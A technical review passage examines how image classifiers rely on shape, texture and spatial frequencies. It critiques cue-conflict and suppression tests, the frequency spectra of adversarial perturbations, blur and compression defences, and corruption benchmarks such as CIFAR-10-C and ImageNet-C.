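Cue-conflict tests don't involve blur. They show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, and a network could prefer texture in a conflict yet recognise objects in ordinary photographs well without it. Geirhos and colleagues also report a result that contradicts the inference from poor accuracy under blur to reliance on texture. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which raised its shape bias to 81%. It was more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 to almost every distortion they tried, but less robust to low-pass filtering. They suggest that the paintings contained too much high-frequency content and that the network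 relied on sharp edges. If so, the network did worse under blur because of how it recognised shape.

(Training on repainted and ordinary pictures together reduced errors on most corruptions in ImageNet-C, including defocus blur. Fragility under blur is therefore not an inevitable cost of learning from repainted pictures.)

The shape bias score also has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets, accuracy fell but shape bias rose. People also found the textures hard to name. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between participants was 0.73 for the shapes and 0.29 for the textures.

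Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict test that shows shape and texture separately, with ten categories for shape (such as clocks and hourglasses) and ten others for texture (such as strawberries and brain coral). ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. I would not read much into how close 0.49 is to an even split, because Kim and colleagues picked categories in which both models and people could recognise the cue, and a different choice could raise or lower the number.

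The two tests also give different results for adversarially trained networks. On cue conflict, these networks show a much higher shape preference than an ordinary network, but on the replacement they show no significant change.

### Measuring reliance by suppression

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three objections to the design of the cue-conflict experiment:

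1. The texture pictures also carry colour and pieces of shape, so a "texture" answer may not come from texture.
2. Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that pools evidence across the whole picture therefore receives more evidence for the texture category.
3. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

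Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the patches. A 3 × 3 grid, with patches about 75 pixels wide, disrupts global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, disrupts local shape. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths a picture but preserves strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

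| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The improvement from modern training supports the claim about texture bias, because the architecture is the same in both ResNet-50 rows.

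Part of the disagreement is over what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues contrast local textures with *global* shape, and they count small shapes as part of a texture, such as the individual bottles in a picture of many bottles. A ResNet-50 that keeps 83% of its accuracy when the global layout is scrambled fits their account quite well. The 28% is harder for them to explain, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each patch untouched, and a network that only collected repetitive patterns should have done much better.

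However, shuffling also creates false edges where patches meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the patch borders from a shuffled picture onto the original. With an 8 × 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, compared with 7% for full shuffling, so about half of the damage could come from the lines, although they also interrupt real contours. ConvNeXtV2, a more modern convolutional network, scored 91% with the lines alone and 35% with full shuffling, so false edges explain little of its loss.

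The choice of pictures probably makes the networks look less dependent on texture than they are. Burgert and colleagues selected mostly the pictures that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, so the classification margins were probably unusually large. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62% under texture smoothing and 24% under local shuffling, though the finer categories also make that test harder. In this test, 88% of classes still depended more on local shape than on texture, but the 38% loss under texture smoothing is considerable.

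### What Gaussian and bilateral filters remove

A bilateral filter is a Gaussian blur in which each neighbour's weight also depends on how similar its colour is:

$$\tilde{x}(p) = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q} e^{-\|p-q\|^2/2\sigma_s^2}\; e^{-\|x(p)-x(q)\|^2/2\sigma_c^2}\; x(q).$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are pixel positions, $x(q)$ is the colour at $q$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ set the tolerance for distance and colour difference, and $W_p$ makes the weights sum to 1. Because the weights depend on the picture, the filter has no fixed transfer function, so we cannot say in advance which frequencies it will remove.

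Burgert and colleagues checked their filters by computing a texture score and a shape score, both equal to 1 for the unaltered picture. The texture score averages the brightness variance in small windows and the share of energy at high frequencies. The shape score measures how well edges match the original by averaging the similarity of edge maps and the correlation of brightness gradients.

| | Texture score | Shape score | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
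|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma = 2$ | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Gaussian blur removed about two thirds of the texture and one third of the shape, as measured by the texture and shape scores, so a network that fails under blur may have lost either kind of information. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under the same blur. The scores don't show how much of the loss came from softened outlines, so the loss isn't clear evidence of considerable texture reliance, as it would usually be interpreted.

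The bilateral filter removes texture with less loss of shape than the blur does, but the difference is smaller than its reputation suggests. It lost 0.43 points of shape score for each point of texture score it removed, while the blur lost 0.52, so at these settings it is mainly a gentler filter than the blur. Its entire advantage on shape comes from gradient correlation.

The settings explain some of this. With $\sigma_c = 170$ on a scale of 0 to 255, a neighbour that differs by 50 levels in one colour channel still gets 96% of the full weight. The filter therefore blurs a grey cat's contour against a grey sofa but largely preserves a zebra's stripes. It separates low contrast from high contrast, which only partly coincides with the distinction between texture and shape.

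Both scores are affected by more than the cue they are meant to measure. Burgert and colleagues count everything above 11 cycles per image as high frequency, a range that includes both earlier estimates of the centre of the human recognition channel (19 and 40). An outline that crosses a window also raises the variance there, so it counts towards the texture score. Jiang and colleagues show that moving a picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the shape score, even though the object's shape stays the same.

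### Texture tasks that survive blur

Burgert and colleagues found that texture smoothing harmed the performance of networks trained on satellite pictures much more than that of networks trained on everyday objects. One would expect the same in other tasks whose categories are textures. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, tested this with microscope images of bowel tissue, photographs of fabrics and photographs of terrain such as grass and leaves. They trained ResNet-50s from scratch on each and applied the mildest of ImageNet-C's graded corruptions.

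Gaussian blur barely reduced accuracy. Fog reduced it by up to 70%.

Şirin and colleagues split each picture into cosine waves, grouped the waves from coarse to fine, and deleted one group at a time from the test pictures. Most of the networks' accuracy depended on a few of the coarsest groups. Blur leaves these groups nearly intact, which explains the networks' accuracy under blur, while fog changes them a great deal. Someone using blur as a test would instead conclude that the networks relied on shape, even though these pictures of tissue contain no object with a recognisable outline.

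Şirin and colleagues then removed the coarsest groups from the training pictures as well and trained new networks. Ordinary accuracy rose by up to 10%, and accuracy under corruption by up to 40%. The coarse content had therefore been a shortcut that was easy to learn but less reliable than the detail it displaced. But two vision transformers trained on fabrics did not improve, which the researchers attribute partly to the people and backgrounds in those photographs.

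On terrain, the shortcut seems to have been mostly average colour. The coarsest group contains only the constant wave for each colour channel, so deleting it removes only the channel's average brightness. Averaged over six training settings, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 76.0% when Şirin and colleagues deleted this group, and only to 76.8% when they deleted whichever number of groups gave the highest accuracy. Blur preserves average colour, so it would not stop a network from identifying grass partly by its green colour.

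After the coarse content was removed, the networks' accuracy under blur improved on some tasks and worsened on others. Learning finer patterns made them better at the task but also more vulnerable to blur, which damages those patterns. A network can therefore do worse under blur because it has learned to use texture that is relevant to the task.

The blur was mild. The lowest setting in ImageNet-C has $\sigma = 1$ pixel, which on a 224-pixel image leaves 73% of the amplitude at 28 cycles per image and 29% at 56. Some of the networks' apparent robustness may come from texture that was still visible, which is another reason why a small drop in accuracy does not establish reliance on shape.

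### The case for texture

Some arguments for the texture account are good. Jiang and colleagues object that Burgert and colleagues compared treatments of unequal strength. The bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling left a shape score of 0.18, so the loss under shuffling might be larger only because shuffling was the stronger treatment.

Their solution is to match the treatments by how much they blur the distinction between categories. They describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features, and use the unaltered pictures to find the directions that best separate the 16 categories. In that space, $J$ is the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them, and the damage done by a treatment is

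$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with a smooth warping of the picture, which creates no false edges, and varied the strength of both the warping and the blur. At equal SDI, all five convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy under Gaussian blur than under warping. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

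Matching the damage is the right idea, but this may not be a good measure of it. The separating directions are fitted in up to 512 feature dimensions to only 800 pictures, so they will partly reflect chance patterns in those pictures. Almost any alteration will then lower $J$, whether or not it removes information about the category. Computing the SDI of a five-pixel shift would be a quick test of this. The treatment for texture is also still Gaussian blur, which lowered the shape measures in Jiang and colleagues' own check. The experiment shows only that these networks tolerate warping better than blur, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the treatments and the features.

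Evidence from unaltered photographs would avoid these difficulties. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (*Err on the Side of Texture*, 2024) recorded which objects a network predicts for images of pure texture, and used these predictions to assign a texture to each ImageNet photograph. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the usual texture for their class and those with a different texture. In ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence, over 90% of the images had a texture that did not match their true class.

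These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem because the method assigns textures using the network's own outputs. A photograph is labeled "honeycombed" when the network's output for it resembles its output for honeycomb textures. If the network misclassifies a photograph as a honeycomb, the photograph will therefore tend to receive a texture that doesn't fit its true class, whatever caused the mistake. Hoak and colleagues asked ten people to check the textures by choosing among four options. Agreement exceeded 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but was only 13% for "cobwebbed", below the 25% expected by chance. Repeating the analysis with textures assigned by people would remove the circularity.

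Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, offer evidence that the importance of texture depends on the task. They compared an ordinary network with one whose filters sample more widely spaced pixels, a change that increases shape bias. The shape-biased network scored 3.1 points higher on sketches and 26.5 points lower on dog breeds. The two networks were practically equal on a dataset consisting entirely of textures (46.6% and 46.8%), so the shape-biased network may have done worse on breeds because it lost some fine detail other than coat texture.

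Inferring reliance on texture from accuracy under blur also assumes that texture lies at high frequencies. Şirin and colleagues' retraining results partly support this, since the networks classified textures better once they could no longer use the coarsest waves. But for fabrics, the best result came from deleting 17 groups, which reach only about 8 cycles per image, and deleting high frequencies reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks. The useful texture could therefore lie largely in the middle of the spectrum, where a mild blur leaves much of it intact.

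### Controls that would support the inference

To show that a network fails under blur because texture is missing, a tester would need to separate texture from outlines within the same frequencies. One way is to take pictures with a marked object boundary and make two versions of each. The first blurs the inside of the object but keeps a narrow strip along its contours sharp, and the second blurs only the strip. The strip would have to include contours inside the object, such as the edge of a dog's ear. If the network relies on texture, its accuracy should fall much more on the first version, provided that both versions remove the same energy in each frequency band.

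Retraining the network on blurred pictures, as in the filtering experiments above, would show whether those pictures still contain enough information to classify them. If they do, the original network's failure on them is weak evidence about which cue it needs.

If a model relies on texture, it should also fail at a smaller $\sigma$ on classes with fine textures, such as fur, than on classes with coarse ones, such as a zebra's stripes. The comparison has to allow for differences between the classes' margins on the unaltered pictures.

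A small loss under blur needs different checks. The tester should first confirm that the blur removed the relevant texture, for example by asking people to name the texture in the blurred pictures. The tester should then change the average colour and coarse shading without altering the outlines, and, in a separate test, distort the outlines without altering colour or shading. These tests demonstrate reliance on shape only if the network withstands the first change and fails under the second. Şirin and colleagues' terrain networks, which lost so much accuracy in fog, would probably fail when colour and shading change.

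## The frequency content of adversarial perturbations

Many researchers used to assume that adversarial perturbations were high-frequency noise. According to Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, this belief arose because people usually cannot see the perturbations and because early defences that blurred or compressed attacked pictures had some success. If the belief were right, high-frequency noise would be an easy substitute for an attack, and a low-pass filter would be a good defence.

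### How to measure an attack's spectrum

Yin and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Run PGD on every test image.
2. Subtract the clean image from the attacked one, which leaves the perturbation $\delta$.
3. Take the Fourier transform of $\delta$ and record the amplitude of each wave.
4. Average the amplitudes over the images that the network now misclassifies.

Adversarial perturbations for an ordinarily trained network had a nearly flat frequency spectrum. Photographs have much weaker high frequencies than low ones, so the perturbations were high-frequency compared with photographs, but they also contained low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs.

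People can describe an attack with a flat spectrum as either evenly spread across frequencies or strongly high-frequency. Like white noise, it has about three quarters of its energy in the top octave, which would dominate a plot by octave.

The spectrum also does not show which part of the perturbation fools the network. Huang and colleagues tested this by filtering the perturbation and adding what was left to the untouched image. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part did more damage to an ordinary network than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth, but on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (64-pixel photographs), the low-frequency part did more damage.

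Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, combined the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of the clean one. If $P$ is the low-pass filter, the result is

$$P(x+\delta) + (x - Px) = x + P\delta,$$

so this is the same experiment as Huang and colleagues'. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation did most of the damage. In an adversarially trained one, the low and middle frequencies did.

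Because this design filters only the perturbation and leaves the photograph intact, it also meets an objection that Maiya and colleagues raise against blurring attacked images. Their objection is that a tester who removes the high frequencies should also try removing the low ones, but that removes much of what identifies the object.

### Attacks restricted to low frequencies

Attacks restricted to low frequencies gave early evidence that adversarial perturbations don't have to be high-frequency. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) split ImageNet images into cosine waves, as JPEG compression does, and let the attacker change only those with the lowest frequencies. In one experiment, an attacker with full access to a ResNet-50 could change waves of up to about 14 cycles per image in each direction, which make up 2,352 of the image's 150,528 dimensions.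 The attack succeeded on every image. Its success rate fell to 95.5% with 588 dimensions and 56% with 147.

Restricting the perturbation to 2,352 dimensions raised the mean squared error by a factor of 2.5, so the perturbation's L2 norm was about 1.6 times as large. For a random subspace with 1/64 of the dimensions, the formula of Fawzi and colleagues predicts a norm 8 times as large. If the decision boundary is nearly flat, the factor of 1.6 means that the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies hold about 40% of the gradient's energy. This estimate is rough because the errors are averages over many images.

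The same calculation predicts that random noise confined to those frequencies should shift the margin about five times as much as white noise of equal norm. Guo and colleagues did find that noise at those frequencies caused the most errors and white noise the fewest.

A smaller search space might have helped the attacker regardless of which frequencies it contained. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, therefore compared attacks restricted to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. The low-frequency attack always did best of the four. It did worse than an unrestricted attack against an ordinary network and better only against defended networks, which were about as vulnerable to it as undefended ones. They suggest that adversarial training had reduced the networks' weaknesses mainly outside the low frequencies.

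The "low-frequency" range in the main comparisons was broad, allowing the attacker to use waves up to 64 cycles per image on a 299-pixel picture, equivalent to 48 on a 224-pixel one. This range includes both estimates of the centre of the human recognition channel. The comparisons show that an attack can work without changing the finest detail, but they don't show that changing only the coarse layout is enough.

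Low-frequency perturbations may be easier to see. Sharma and colleagues could see theirs at an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Maiya and colleagues, whose ImageNet experiments used 4/255, report that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on larger images. Both could be right, since the first limit is four times the second.

### Differences between datasets

Maiya and colleagues argue that the dataset determines an attack's frequency content. They attacked ResNet-18 networks with PGD and measured which frequencies in the perturbation most affected the output. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these frequencies were high, and adversarial training lowered them. For Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, those frequencies were already low to middle before adversarial training.

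Another experiment confined attacks to one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinary network and low-frequency attacks worked best against the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved accuracy at all frequencies without reversing the pattern.

The small size of CIFAR-10 pictures is probably not the main cause of this pattern, because Maiya and colleagues found similar behaviour when they trained networks on shrunken ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet pictures. The pattern also held for a VGG-16 network and for L2 attacks.

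In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) compared CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a dataset of house-number images that are also 32 pixels wide. A network trained normally on SVHN was sensitive to noise at low frequencies but not at the highest ones, while one trained on CIFAR-10 was sensitive to both. They then penalised networks for giving different outputs on an image and its low-pass-filtered copy. The best SVHN network trained this way kept 41% accuracy under PGD, while the same method gave 0% on CIFAR-10.

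The frequency content of adversarial perturbations depends on the network as well as the data. Like Yin and colleagues, Bernhard and colleagues found that perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a nearly flat spectrum. But when they trained a network on low-pass-filtered CIFAR-10 images, its perturbations were mostly low-frequency. Huang and colleagues saw the same shift on several datasets, and in some of their plots the spectrum had a square outline like that of the filter used in training.

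Bernhard and colleagues also conclude that perturbations confined to high frequencies are inefficient. The perturbations they made by attacking networks trained only on high frequencies transferred poorly to an ordinary network. But the transfer may have been poor because the networks, trained on such different images, had learned different features. Attacking the ordinary network directly is a better test, and Maiya and colleagues' high-frequency attacks on CIFAR-10 worked well.

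### Transformers and vision-language models

The results above come from convolutional networks. Chen and colleagues compared several of these with three vision transformers by passing attacked and clean pictures through the same low-pass filter. When only low frequencies remained, the convolutional networks did about equally well on attacked and clean CIFAR-10 pictures, but the transformers did 10 to 20 percentage points worse on the attacked ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks on transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies.

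Testing on filtered photographs may overstate the role of low frequencies in attacks on unfiltered ones. Filtering probably reduces the model's classification margins, so a weak remnant of the perturbation could change a label that it would not change on the unfiltered photograph. Chen and colleagues ran the cleaner experiment, which leaves the photograph unfiltered, only on ResNet-18.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text. Low-frequency attacks on its vision transformer needed a perturbation limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255.

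Part of this eightfold difference comes from the larger number of waves at higher frequencies. Nie and colleagues give 0 to 30 cycles per image as an example of a low band, which contains about 6% of the waves in a 224-pixel picture. If they used this band in the comparison and CLIP were equally sensitive to every wave, an attacker using the remaining frequencies would still have roughly a fourfold advantage, though this estimate strictly applies only under an L2 limit. So CLIP seems more sensitive to the higher frequencies, but by less than the factor of eight suggests.

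The two studies also conflict less than their wording implies. CIFAR-10 images contain no frequencies above 23 cycles per image, even along the diagonal, so Nie and colleagues would class every frequency in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 images as low. Running both tests on the same transformer, with bands measured in cycles per image, would show whether any disagreement remains.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* tested the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B on 400 multiple-choice questions. PGD attacks were highly effective whether they used low frequencies, high frequencies or the full spectrum. This is good evidence that the model is vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations.

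The random-noise result from the same experiment is harder to accept. Noise of strength at most 16/255 changed about half the answers, whichever frequency band it was in. In the paper's main experiments, rotating the picture changed only 12% of answers, and writing a misleading answer on it changed 19%. A processing step other than the noise may have changed many of the answers. Running the same procedure with the noise set to zero would test this.

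### Blur and compression as defences

A classifier with a blur in front of it is just another classifier, and an attacker can attack the combination. Blur is a linear operation, so the gradient passes through it easily. If $G$ is a symmetric blur, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(Gx),y\big) = G\,\nabla_z\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=Gx}.$$

The attacker's gradient is a blurred version of the usual one, so PGD automatically searches for perturbations that survive the blur. The defence works only if the network resists such perturbations, and Yin and colleagues argue from their heat maps that an ordinary network doesn't.

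JPEG compression makes gradients useless, but an attacker can search without them. Guo and colleagues used the boundary attack, which needs only the network's labels. It starts from a misclassified noise image and moves towards the photograph in random steps, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. On an undefended ResNet-50, low-frequency steps cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. With JPEG compression in place, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress, while the low-frequency version reduced the perturbation to an average L2 norm of about 12 within 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version also got past a defence that reduced the number of brightness levels, and it used no knowledge of either defence.

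Sharma and colleagues tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition, including a trained denoiser and median smoothing. Their low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often with the winning denoiser as without it, even though they had computed the perturbations on the network alone.

Filtering still appears as a defence in recent work. Chen and colleagues found that low-pass filtering raised the accuracy of convolutional networks on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures from 0% to about 40%, and recommend it as an effective remedy. But they computed the perturbations against the unfiltered network, so the 40% measures how often those perturbations fail after filtering, not how well the filtered network would resist an attack designed for it.

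Nie and colleagues tested low-pass filtering as a baseline defence for CLIP. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations limited to 4/255, accuracy with filtering was 31% on general objects and 8% on fine-grained categories, compared with 79% and 68% on clean pictures. Their own defence adjusts each suspicious picture so that CLIP's internal representation of it moves towards that of a blurred copy. It raised accuracy under attack to 66% on general objects and 60% on fine-grained categories.

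These numbers are probably too optimistic. Under PGD with the same limit, their defence scored 75.4% on attacked fine-grained pictures and 74.8% on clean ones. The attack should have lowered accuracy, not raised it, so it cannot have taken proper account of the defence.

### Using the attack's spectrum to measure sensitivity

An attack's spectrum can also be used to measure how sensitive a network is to each frequency band. For the linear classifier described earlier, each band's share of the energy in the smallest L2 attack equals its share of the squared weights. Huang and colleagues found that the damage from different parts of the perturbation broadly matched the Fourier heat maps, and concluded that attacks adapt to the frequencies where a network is fragile. Shao and colleagues used the share of attack energy in each band to compare neurally guided networks, whose training draws on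 brain recordings.

However, the spectrum also depends on the attack's step rule. PGD with an L-infinity limit keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Maiya and colleagues point out that this leaks low-frequency information into high frequencies, while L2 steps do not. If gradient values at neighbouring pixels are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, their signs have correlation

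$$\rho_{\text{sign}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho.$$

The sign step reduces a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring pixels to 0.33, which flattens the spectrum. Some of the flatness observed by Yin and colleagues, among others, could therefore come from PGD rather than the network. Maiya and colleagues found similar trends with L2 attacks, which supports broad comparisons between datasets but not exact energy shares.

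The attacker's other choices can change the spectrum even more:

- *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that searches the compressed representation used by an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. Its perturbations were concentrated near zero frequency, while pixel-based attacks had more high-frequency content.
- *TESSER* (2025) added a smoothness term to an attack on vision transformers, which lowered the high-frequency share to about 45–47%. This share comes from the logarithm of the spectrum, so it is not comparable with ordinary energy shares.
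- *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) uses only middle and high frequencies, because changes at low frequencies were visible.

Yin and colleagues say that, for this reason, the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not a well-defined subject, and that this has led to many false claims about detecting attacks. A spectrum is more useful for comparing networks if the tester runs the same L2 attack on all of them. The tester could then add filtered parts of each perturbation back to the clean image to see whether the bands with the most energy also do the most damage.

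### What blur and band noise add to an attack score

Strong attacks reduce most ordinarily trained networks to almost zero accuracy, so accuracy under attack is useless for comparing them. A filter test can add a lot to the comparison, as Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show. They trained one of their three ResNet-18 networks only on images filtered to the central 16 × 16 frequencies, which reach about 8 cycles per image.

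| Training | Accuracy, up to 4 cycles kept | Accuracy, up to 8 cycles kept | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18% | 47% | 94% | 0% |
| Low-pass-filtered pictures | 45% | 91% | 92% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 58% | 79% | 82% | 52% |

PGD does not distinguish the first two networks, but removing the frequencies above 8 cycles per image separates them by 44 points. Like removing frequencies, adding band noise requires no gradients, and it can show which frequencies disturb a network, whereas a single accuracy figure under attack shows only that some perturbation does.

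However, neither these tests nor a failed attack sets a lower limit on a network's worst-case accuracy. Blur is especially uninformative about the worst case because it changes the picture in a single fixed way. On pictures that kept only the frequencies up to 8 cycles, the network trained on filtered pictures beat the adversarially trained one by 12 points, but it failed on nearly every picture under PGD.

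## Experiments that change frequency reliance through training

If robust networks respond mostly to low frequencies, that tendency might cause their robustness, result from it, or do neither. Researchers can test this by changing which frequencies a network relies on and measuring its robustness again. Some put a fixed filter in front of the network, some alter the training images, and some add a second training goal based on brain recordings. Each method also changes other things about the network, so conclusions are most reliable when several methods give the same result.

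### Trade-offs on CIFAR-10-C

Yin and colleagues trained a single architecture on CIFAR-10 in six ways. For two of the networks, they filtered the images during both training and testing. One of these filters was low-pass and kept waves of up to 7 cycles per image in each direction. They trained another network with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, but removed its brightness and contrast changes because these are also in the benchmark.

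| Training | Clean | Gaussian blur | Shot noise | Fog | Low contrast | Average, 15 corruptions | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 73% | 68% | 90% | 82% | 77% | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 94% | 79% | 92% | 72% | 57% | 83% | 98 |
| Adversarial | 87% | 82% | 83% | 73% | 77% | 81% | 108 |
| Low-pass filter in front | 92% | 89% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 83% | 89 |
| High-pass filter in front | 94% | 65% | 54% | 88% | 78% | 68% | 144 |
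| AutoAugment | 97% | 88% | 78% | 95% | 95% | 86% | 64 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under Gaussian blur from 73% to 82% but lowered it under fog from 90% to 73%. Yin and colleagues explain this by the frequencies each corruption changes. Relative to the spectrum of a photograph, blur and noise mostly change high frequencies, while fog and low contrast mostly change low ones. A network that has learned to ignore high frequencies is therefore more accurate under blur and noise but less accurate when low frequencies change.

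The network with the low-pass filter is a more direct test because it never trained on noise or attacks. Its 89% under blur was almost guaranteed, since the filter had already removed most of what the blur removes. Its losses under fog and low contrast are better evidence that depending on low frequencies can hurt performance.

On ImageNet, a low-pass filter raised accuracy under defocus blur from 50% to 58% but cut it under fog from 57% to 40%. A high-pass filter did the reverse, cutting accuracy under defocus blur to 44% and raising it under fog to 65%. These results would be strong evidence for the frequency explanation if the high-pass filter were more ordinary, but as defined, it removes only the waves that are constant along one side of the image, which are less than 1% of the total. One of these waves is the average brightness, which fog changes, so much of the gain under fog might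 come from removing it.

Some of the adversarially trained network's losses also come from its lower accuracy on clean images. Measured from each network's own clean accuracy, it lost more than the ordinary network in fog (15 points against 6) but less at low contrast (10 against 14). Low contrast did hurt the networks trained with noise or behind the low-pass filter more than the ordinary network, and they lost 37 and 23 points respectively.

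### Why average accuracy and mCE disagree

Adversarial training improved average accuracy but worsened mCE, because mCE divides each error by the baseline's. To see which corruptions were responsible, let $A_c$ be a network's accuracy on corruption $c$, averaged over severities, and let $A^0_c$ and $E^0_c$ be the baseline's accuracy and error. Rearranging the definition of mCE gives

$$\mathrm{mCE} = 1 - \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{A_c - A^0_c}{E^0_c}.$$

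The ordinary network, the baseline here, had 10% error under fog and 43% under glass blur. In the sum above, a point lost under fog therefore counts 4.3 times as much as a point gained under glass blur. Adversarial training raised accuracy by 23 points under glass blur and lowered it by 17 under fog. The gain is larger in average accuracy, but it contributes only 0.54 to the sum, while the loss contributes −1.73.

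Fog and brightness changes account for the whole deterioration. Without these two corruptions, the adversarially trained network's mCE would be 84. Brightness changes lowered this network's accuracy by only 0.2 points from its clean level, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary network. It scores badly on brightness because of mistakes that it also makes on clean images.

The drop from clean accuracy is a better measure of how much corruption harms a network. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy fell by 6 points for the adversarially trained network and 19 for the ordinary one. Someone choosing a network to use would care more about its accuracy under each corruption, ideally weighted by how often that corruption occurs.

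### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency content fully explained these results, training on noise with fog's spectrum should protect a network against fog. To test this, Yin and colleagues measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each wave on average, then added random noise with the same strength at each wave to the training images.

Accuracy on foggy images fell, the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts. It dropped from 96% to 91% at the mildest fog level and from 74% to 46% at the most severe. Yet the network's Fourier heat map showed that it had become more robust to added low-frequency waves. Fog is strongest at low frequencies, so a band-noise test would have shown an improvement there.

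Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have so much of their content at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that a spectrum leaves out how a corruption relates to the picture. Reducing contrast shows this most simply. It replaces each pixel value $x$ by $m + a(x-m)$, where $m$ is the average brightness and $a$ is less than 1. The change is

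$$-(1-a)(x-m),$$

a faint negative of the picture itself. A network could undo it by rescaling. Random noise with the same spectrum has no such relation to the picture, so a network cannot undo it and may learn to discount low frequencies instead. Fog does some of both, since it lays a pattern of haze over the picture and also makes the picture's own content fainter.

The trade-off between blur and fog is also avoidable. AutoAugment improved accuracy under both, and under every other corruption except pixelation. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all but one of the corruptions and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was 94% when that was Gaussian blur and 91% when it was fog. Varied training data seems to protect a network better than shifting its reliance towards low or high frequencies.

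### Adversarial training on ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 results only partly carry over to larger photographs. In *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) tested publicly available ImageNet networks on the altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare networks with people. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, XCiT-S12, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

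| Pictures | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | XCiT-S12, ordinary | XCiT-S12, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass-filtered | 39% | 39% | 47% | 40% |
| High-pass-filtered | 34% | 31% | 70% | 37% |
| Uniform noise | 38% | 26% | 56% | 40% |
| Reduced contrast | 84% | 29% | 99% | 48% |
| Shape and texture in conflict (answers matching shape) | 17% | 43% | 26% | 47% |

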